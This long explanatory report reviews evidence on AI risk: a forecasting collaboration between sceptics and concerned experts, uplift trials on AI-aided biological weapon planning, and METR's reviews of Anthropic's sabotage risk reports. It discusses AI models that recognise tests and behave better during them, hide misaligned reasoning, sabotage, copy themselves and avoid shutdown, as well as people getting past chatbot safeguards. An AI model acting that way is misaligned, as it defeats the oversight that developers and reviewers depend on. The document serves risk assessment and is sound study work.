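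The sceptics first read a series of essays that argued for taking AI risk seriously. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Both summarised the other's view and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change someone's estimate. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into quick forecasting questions, which took participants about ten minutes each. They also asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four longer questions.

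All the forecasts concerned an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100. The term meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate after | 0.12% | 20% |
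| Average estimate before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Average estimate after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their average fell, so as a group they hardly moved. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to talk about regulation. The discussions therefore account for only part of a small change.

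Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. The sceptics had also spent a median of 80 hours on the project, so it is hard to argue that they had never encountered the case for concern. The study is a weaker test of whether worried experts have listened to good sceptics, because the concerned participants put in fewer hours and the organisers did not set them a matching course of sceptical reading.

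The choice of participants also made agreement less likely. People with firm views at either end have usually already heard and rejected some objections. Experts who put the risk at 2% or 5% might have moved more, but the study had no such group.

### A crux in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a concerned forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. Both consider the same crux, such as whether an AI system will escape its developer's control by 2030.

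| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk today | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| Chance that the crux comes true | 20% | 5% | |
| Risk if it comes true | 30% | 10.5% | 19.5 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 points |

Each forecaster's overall probability must equal the average of their conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely they think each condition is. For the concerned forecaster, 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, and for the sceptic, 0.05 × 10.5% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 1%.

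The gap grows if the crux comes true and shrinks if it doesn't. An organiser who wants to know what to expect needs a single probability for the crux, and the average of the two forecasts is 12.5%. The expected gap is then 0.125 × 19.5 + 0.875 × 4.5, or about 6.4 points, which is 29% less than today's. (Rosenberg and colleagues combine probabilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds. That gives 10.3% here and an expected gap of about 6.0 points.)

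Neither forecaster expects their own estimate to change on average, because it already allows for both outcomes, but each expects the other's to change. The concerned forecaster gives the crux a 20% chance, so she expects the sceptic to end up at 2.5% on average. He gives it 5%, so he expects her to come down to about 6.3% on average. If both gave the crux the same probability, the expected gap would stay at 9 points, even though the answer would still move them both. Organisers should therefore look for questions on which the two sides predict different things, not just questions that both sides find important.

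The result also depends on how the organiser measures disagreement. The concerned forecaster's estimate is now ten times the sceptic's, and would remain so if the crux turned out false. If the crux came true, it would be less than three times the sceptic's, so the two would be closer by ratio but more than twice as far apart in percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure, on the grounds that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

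### The cruxes they found

None of the study's questions closed anywhere near 29% of the gap. The best question was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Those abilities are close to what the agent in the invented chain would need. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, some version of this question reduced expected disagreement more than any other.

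For a typical pair, the expected reduction in disagreement was about 5%. The sceptic in that pair put the probability of the catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. This gap of 22.7 points would grow to about 30 if METR found the abilities and shrink to about 19 if it didn't. The pair thought a negative finding more likely, so the expected gap fell by roughly one point.

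Most of the expected agreement would come from concerned participants becoming less worried after several quiet years. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if METR found dangerous abilities, but gave this finding only a 1% chance, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant. Some concerned participants would find it reassuring, because it would show that evaluators can catch dangerous abilities in time.

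Several popular talking points were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate at all if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, if the US government required testing of AI systems before release, or if Democrats and Republicans split over AI. A minister who treats strong economic growth as a sign of danger or safety is relying on evidence that neither group finds informative.

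Much faster economic growth did matter to the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. When asked about a year before 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15%, ten of the 22 participants thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some argued that highly productive AI must be fairly controllable, and others that it would be powerful enough to be dangerous.

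Trust was also an obstacle. For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change theirs. This question was the most likely to push the groups further apart, so policymakers shouldn't expect a declaration by prominent researchers to settle the argument, whichever side it supports.

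### The same dangers, centuries apart

The five per cent figure is the contribution of one good question, and Rosenberg and colleagues did not examine what would happen if several surprising results arrived together. Even so, they conclude that the short-term questions they studied leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

Much of the disagreement concerns timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Many sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and a delay before businesses adopted what researchers had built.

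The groups came closer to agreeing when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When AI first causes such a harm | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

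(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%.) A sceptic with these views could support decades of research on controlling AI and still see no reason to halt a release this year.

The groups also reasoned differently about long chains of events. The sceptics tended to list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has five items, and each item has a 50% chance given the ones before it. Multiplying these chances gives the sceptic a 3% chance of extinction and the concerned forecaster a 3% chance of survival. The result depends on which list a forecaster writes, and the calculation gives no reason to choose one over the other. The invented chain in this report lists what would have to go wrong, as the sceptics did. Someone equally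 careful who started from the safeguards that all have to work might reach a much higher figure.

Different views about evidence lay behind this choice. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and started from how slowly the world usually changes. Concerned participants replied that species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, and that no past technology is a good guide to AI. Neither attitude is foolish, and no test of a monitor would settle which suits this problem.

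The conditional forecasts may be unreliable. One question asked about two separate incidents by 2030 in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such incidents would put the risk of catastrophe at 37%. When the organisers asked for about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate, though one person gave 90% and another 6%. Perhaps the longer version made people think about how governments would react. Policymakers shouldn't treat a quick answer of this kind as a reliable account of how someone will respond.

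### Scoring the short-term forecasts

By mid-2025, the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three concerned the language-model tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

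| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. If the four outcomes are treated as independent, multiplying their ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But the same general improvement in language models lay behind all four, and if they count as a single surprise, the odds are closer to 2.5 to 1.

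Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the results also don't show that experts are better at predicting technology. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

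The tournament's organisers hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but so far they can't. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median did not clearly beat a simple formula that extended existing trends.

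The AI results still matter to part of the sceptics' case. Someone who thinks AI won't rival human power until 2450 should be less confident of that after such a large error about 2025. The sceptics' estimates were also low because they doubted that a powerful AI system would want to harm anyone, and the error is little evidence either way on that question.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The institute has also convened panels on AI progress and on AI-enabled biological risk, and in 2025 it announced another panel that would survey experts about AI repeatedly. Repeated forecasts should make it easier to see whether people revise their views when their forecasts turn out to be wrong, which a single tournament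 can't show.

### Is a lasting disagreement a failure?

If the 2023 study was meant to produce a figure that both sides accept, it failed. After eight weeks, the concerned group's median was still more than 150 times the sceptics'. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses arguments about AI risk from a popular podcast and similarly concludes that people disagree mainly about causes and forecasts and less about morals. It presents this analysis as a way for bystanders to learn much of what such a study shows about the debate, without months of meetings.

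Podcast guests rarely say how likely they think a future test result is, or how that result would change their estimate. The collaboration got those numbers from people on both sides, and the numbers showed which popular arguments made no difference to anyone. It also gave governments a reason to pay for regular, independent tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves and resist shutdown. The results would inform both groups, which have already said roughly how they would respond.

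Stating the disagreement openly also has some value. Ezra Karger, one of the study's leaders, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people in policy debates constantly rely on forecasts without saying what they are. He accepts that both groups may be wrong.

Averaging 0.12% and 20% would give a minister about 10%, which misrepresents both groups. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6, and reporting a single number would hide how little anyone knows about those three sides. The minister should see both estimates and the reasons for them.

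The gap may matter less to her decision than she feared. Several sceptics were not reassured by their own figures. One called the risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes", and another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance. If a safeguard is justified at the sceptics' estimate, the government can adopt it before the dispute is resolved. The dispute matters for measures that only the higher estimate would justify, such as a long halt to AI development.

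Extinction by 2100 is also about the hardest subject for this method, because most of the useful evidence doesn't exist yet and the participants will never see the final answer. A developer and its critics could start with something narrower, like the monitoring drill, and have a result within weeks. AI may also make the work less laborious. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues have already used it to help psychologists on opposite sides of a dispute. If the engineer and the critic still disagree after their drill, they can at least see whether they differ about the drill or about what a real agent would do, and design the next drill to test that difference.

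## Teams that play the attacker: evidence on AI and biological misuse

A company can test a disputed monitor with a drill because it owns both the monitor and the agent. Misuse is harder to test because the attacker is a stranger and researchers can't let volunteers carry out a real attack. Instead, they give volunteers part of the attacker's task, or a safe imitation of it, and compare people who have AI with people who don't. They call the difference uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI than with other tools alone.

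Several of these trials concern biological weapons, which AI companies and governments rank among the most serious dangers of AI. In a typical risk pathway, someone who wants to start an epidemic gets advice from a chatbot, obtains materials, makes a pathogen in a laboratory and releases it before anyone notices. Each trial covers at most two of these steps.

The organisers assign volunteers to the two groups at random, so the groups start out alike on average. Both groups get the internet, because a chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little to the danger. Ideally, the graders don't know who had AI. The organisers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on, to measure what an ordinary user can get from the product, or switch them off, to measure what someone could get by defeating them.

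### Fifteen teams plan an attack

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early RAND exercise of this kind, which used chatbots from the summer of 2023. Fifteen teams of three played groups planning a biological attack. They had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Twelve teams had relevant research experience, and three of these took on each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot.

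Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, graded the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each expert first graded the plans alone. The group then met to discuss each plan, starting with the expert who had given it the lowest grade, followed by the one who had given it the highest, and everyone graded it again. The final score was the geometric mean of a biological and an operational grade, so good logistics could not make up for unworkable biology. For example, grades of 9 and 1 give a score of 3, while an ordinary average would give 5.

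The plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average than those written without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). But twelve teams are too few to show that AI made no difference. The 95% interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from roughly 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better.

A single team could also shift the result. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing its scenario, and scored lower than both AI teams given the same scenario. Excluding that scenario increases the average gap from 0.22 to 0.56 points.

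The low grades are more useful to a policymaker than the comparison. No plan reached the "satisfactory" range. Adding 0.8 points to the internet-only average of 3.5 gives 4.3, which still means a plan with multiple flaws on the graders' scale. RAND could therefore reasonably say that these chatbots did not bring teams like these close to a workable plan, but it had only weak grounds for saying that they didn't help at all.

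Results from three extra teams suggested that who was on a team mattered more than the chatbot. Two teams with little knowledge of biology or AI came last and third from last. A team skilled at getting around safeguards came first with a score of 5.24, though its chat records indicated that this was mostly due to careful reading of academic papers. Fewer experts graded that team's plan, and they did not hold the discussion that had lowered the other teams' grades by more than half a point on average.

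### When a correction hides a result

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course each answered five written research tasks. Everyone had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Outside experts graded the answers without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

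GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. This difference may be due to the versions of GPT-4 they used rather than the biologists' expertise. The biologists had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

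OpenAI called the uplift mild at most and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. The second finding depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher who runs 50 tests at the usual 5% threshold should expect two or three false alarms by chance. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so with 50 tests it falls to 0.1%. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

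Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argued that the correction was unnecessary and hid a result that OpenAI should have treated as significant. He also pointed out that each group had only 25 people and that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there isn't one. His second point is stronger, because the first depends on which comparisons to count, and reasonable statisticians can disagree about that.

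OpenAI largely conceded the principle, writing that standard methods guard mainly against false positives, whereas a false negative may be far more serious in a test for dangerous capabilities. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that neither the RAND nor the OpenAI experiment was conclusive and that both were useful mainly for improving later experiments.

### Stronger models do better on paper

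Anthropic ran trials on later generations of models. In early 2025 it reported that AI helped novices a little with planning, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Late that year, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high on a written virology task as those who had only the internet. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 such biologists, those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those without it averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but again no plan was fully viable.

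The size of that gap is uncertain because the test divided only 33 people into groups, even if the direction is clear. Anthropic also designed this test of its own product, which would be a bigger worry if it had found no effect, since a company gains little by reporting that its model helps people with dangerous work.

Novices with AI do better on written tests too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial run entirely on computers, novices with AI got over 17% of answers right, compared with about 5% for novices with the internet alone. The trial's headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, while the share of correct answers rose by a factor of about 3.5. AI made no clear difference on one of the benchmarks, which required long written answers about virology.

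RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) seems to reverse its earlier finding. Brent and McKelvey rejected the view that success depends mainly on know-how that nobody can write down. They listed "elements of success" that a model can describe in words and checked whether models described them correctly. They concluded that Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2024, could accurately guide a user through making a live virus.

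That study had no volunteers and no comparison group, so it can't measure uplift. But it challenges a specific assumption in the more reassuring threat models, as a good opposing team should. The two RAND publications are compatible, because chatbots from 2023 could fail to improve a team's plan while their successors gave accurate instructions. Neither publication shows whether a beginner could follow those instructions.

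### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks that imitated the work of building a virus. Of these, 77 had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

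Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by 2.6.

The interval is wide because few people succeeded. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap that about 150 people would have been enough to detect. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

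Suppose a policymaker initially thought AI was equally likely to make no difference or to double the odds of success. The result of such a trial would be "no significant difference" at least 95% of the time if AI made no difference, and still 64% of the time if it doubled the odds. If she heard only that phrase, her confidence that AI makes no difference should rise from 50% to about 60%. The actual counts, which slightly favoured the internet group, would raise it somewhat further.

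Other measures suggested a modest benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose that model after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

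Beginners often couldn't tell when the AI was wrong or work out what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from text. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped them.

The trial's results could overstate or understate what real attackers can do. Participants had a stocked laboratory and the trial tested the tasks separately, which made the work easier than a real project. But participants were not allowed to study at home or ask anyone for advice, and the trial ended after eight weeks.

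### What the transcripts showed

Many people took the result as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this interpretation against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Their team came from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

They focused on one task with a planning step that people could complete on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group passed that step but only 12 of them finished the task, which made the laboratory work look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for a long list of materials that happened to include the right ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The 12 who finished were 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56.

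If everyone who started the task had received a correct plan and done as well as those who found one, about 25 people would have finished, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the models' mistakes explain part of the poor result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of them. A policymaker who accepted the claim that AI can't teach hands-on skill was therefore relying partly on errors that developers have since fixed.

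Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also of SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people use "tacit knowledge" to mean very different abilities. Beginners can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet-only group managed the cell-growing task, far more than the researchers had expected. But hardly anyone completed the whole core sequence, which supports the sceptics.

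### Forecasts that were out of date on arrival

Trials measure individual steps, so someone still has to estimate the risk of the whole pathway. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Both groups forecast the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then under various assumptions about AI.

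| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, at least five years earlier than those participants expected.

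An expert who learns that AI passed the test so early could decide that the test was a poor sign of danger, rather than that the risk had been 1.5% all along. A later survey fits that reading. After the virology result was known, the institute asked 77 people about a similar outbreak in 2028, and their median estimate was still 0.3%. The two panels had different members and slightly different definitions, so the comparison can't show that anyone changed their mind about the test.

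Parry, Williams and colleagues describe that later survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The survey also asked people to predict the Active Site trial's results before they came out.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

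Forecasters who had underestimated AI on a written test later overestimated its usefulness in a laboratory. The virologists, of whom there were only 17, were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk, which is sensible if many outbreaks would come from accidents or from people who already have the skills.

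GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model to convert the results of capability tests into estimates of risk. The estimates range from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, or lower with safeguards, and are highly uncertain. They are close to the experts' figures, but the Forecasting Research Institute helped run a survey for the GovAI work, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

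### What a defending team adds

An exercise with only attackers leaves out everyone who would try to stop them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a beginner who wants to cause an epidemic has a 50% chance of getting useful help past a model's safeguards. With that help, the beginner has a 40% chance of obtaining the materials, then a 10% chance of finishing the laboratory work, and then a 50% chance that nobody notices in time. The chance that all four happen is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%. A trial that gives volunteers an unguarded model and a stocked laboratory measures only the third step, so a minister who took its 10% as the overall chance of success would overstate that chance tenfold.

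Even the 1% applies only to someone who tries. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Of these, 36 involved a biological weapon, about one in 5,800, and at least half of those killed nobody. The record mostly predates capable chatbots, so it is a poor guide to how many people will try once the work looks easier.

A blue team's job is to supply the missing steps, including detection, and defend its figures for them. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had found and blocked five cases in which scientists were using Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Its monitoring therefore catches some cases, but the company can't count the ones it missed, so a red team would have to send in realistic test cases and see how many get through.

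Another safeguard is for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, but Gounder points to gaps in the American rules. In the 2025 forecasts, mandatory screening combined with protected and proprietary AI models lowered the estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about 89% of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. The 0.4% estimate applies only if all these measures are in place, and developers still release capable models that anyone can download and modify.

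Developers also limit access. Anthropic sells one model in two forms, and its September *System Card* (2026) describes the public one, Claude Fable 5.1, as having extra safeguards in biology. R&D World reports that Fable 5.1 passes flagged questions about life-science research to the weaker Opus 5, while selected American organisations can apply for the unrestricted form by invitation. A defending team should take into account that these limits also hinder legitimate work. Anthropic concedes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology and drug development.

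Defenders can also reduce the harm after a release. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* proposes earlier warning, better diagnostics and faster development of medical treatments, partly by giving trusted defenders access to the company's models. An uplift trial can't measure these effects because it ends when the volunteer finishes the task.

The right defence depends on the attacker. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but governments mostly have to deter a state programme. A trial with undergraduates provides evidence about what a lone beginner could do, but almost none about a state programme.

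Blue teams can be overconfident too. In the invented chain, someone clever enough to get past the chatbot's safeguards may also be good at deceiving a supplier. If such a person's chance of obtaining materials is 0.8, the overall probability doubles to 2%. A blue team that tests each safeguard separately, against average attackers, will miss this.

Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) observe in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* that researchers have done a great deal to evaluate the danger, but that practical steps to reduce it remain underdeveloped. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine strategies that RAND has since set out for governments, companies and health services, and presents the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable.

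### The evidence in late 2026

It is largely settled that AI helps both beginners and trained biologists with written work, and the models have improved since most of the trials were run. In its *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model could help people make known biological or chemical weapons, but that it falls short of the threshold for new ones. Anthropic called the second judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

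The laboratory evidence is thin and old. The Active Site trial tested models from mid-2025, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues were still discussing a trial of more advanced models as future work. Forecasters who had seen the first result expected little change, with a median prediction that 7% of beginners with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These panels have been far too high on some results and far too low on others, so the trial is still needed to check their forecasts. Trained scientists also need their own laboratory trial, since they have skills that beginners lack and could get more out of the same advice.

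A repeat of the same size would probably also leave the main question open. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 250 to 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is three or four times as many as Active Site had, for eight weeks each, and the models would be out of date by publication. Organisers can learn more from fewer people by scoring how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps.

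They can also report the largest uplift consistent with the data, which is about 2.6 for the 2025 trial. A policymaker could multiply the laboratory step in a threat model by 2.6 and see whether the safeguards still keep the total below her limit. In the invented chain with independent safeguards, the total would rise from 1% to 2.6%.

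## Outside review of a developer's written risk argument

Uplift trials, drills and expert forecasts each provide evidence for part of a threat model. A developer that wants to release an AI model has to combine such evidence and argue that the total risk is acceptable. A risk report sets out that argument in writing. In an outside review, people who don't work for the developer check whether the evidence supports each claim in the report.

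An outside reviewer does not have to argue for a particular side. The 1976 panel on Soviet objectives set out to make a case against the official estimate, so the White House learned very little from the fact that it made one. A policymaker learns more when a reviewer who was free to agree disagrees. The reviewer's agreement is also informative if she explains what convinced her.

A reader can find some weaknesses from the structure of the argument alone. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic divides its case about misaligned AI into eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour without the company knowing is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It judges that two of these lines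 of evidence support "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. For example, if the behavioural tests miss some kinds of misalignment, the good record of earlier models may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because those models passed similar tests.

### From draft to published review

Anthropic and METR, the non-profit that evaluates AI models, first tried the procedure in 2025, on the pilot sabotage report by Bowman and colleagues. It runs roughly as follows:

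1. The developer's staff write a draft, including passages that they will remove from the public version.
2. A stress-testing team inside the company looks for weaknesses in it.
3. An outside reviewer reads the draft, asks for more evidence and sends back objections.
4. The developer answers, edits the report and publishes it, and the reviews appear beside it.

Anthropic finished the main draft of its pilot sabotage risk report on 20 August 2025 and edited it after the reviews came in. The company argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", and that the same assessment would hold for later models within a defined scope. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published that October, agreed with the assessment of sabotage risk. The stress-testing team and METR also commented on whether Anthropic had good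 reasons for removing passages from the report. Anthropic treated the exercise as practice for reports that its own safety policy might later require.

Correcting a report in response to a review improves it, but if the developer does this before publication, readers can't tell what mistakes the reviewer found. In March and May 2026, METR addressed this by publishing two reviews each time, one of the original report and one of the revised version. It recommends reading the review of the original.

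### Would the tests have caught a saboteur?

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It thought Anthropic had mostly presented the evidence clearly, but found the reasoning weak in several places and wanted more analysis and experiments.

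METR's main disagreement was about how likely the tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour were to detect a problem if there was one. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models like this one are dangerously misaligned, and that safe models always pass the tests. If the tests catch 90% of the dangerous models, a model that passes has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If they catch only 30%, because most dangerous models recognise that they are being tested, the chance is 7.2%. The developer sees the same clean result in both cases, so it needs separate evidence about how often its tests miss dangerous models. METR therefore recommended investigating more deeply whether the model recognises tests and whether it can disguise misaligned reasoning.

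METR also acknowledged that it would have been less sure of its conclusion without evidence from outside the report. The public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability.

### Grading an argument about automated research

In May 2026 METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's safety case, which covers AI that does research by itself. Such AI could advance its own development faster than people can make it safe, or help develop weapons. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic judged that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or one of its weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

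The argument began with the claim that Opus 4.6 could not easily take over the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and so could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields because it understood AI research best. It reasoned that if the model could not automate AI research, the risk was low in the other fields too. Anthropic could no longer use automated tests to show that the model could not easily do the entry-level job, since its models had reached the top of the scale on most of them. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

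METR began the review on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a chat channel for questions and a non-public document with more of the evidence. METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two finished versions of the review, one assessing the report as it stood and the other assessing the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. METR published both on 8 May. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it allowed it and removed nothing.

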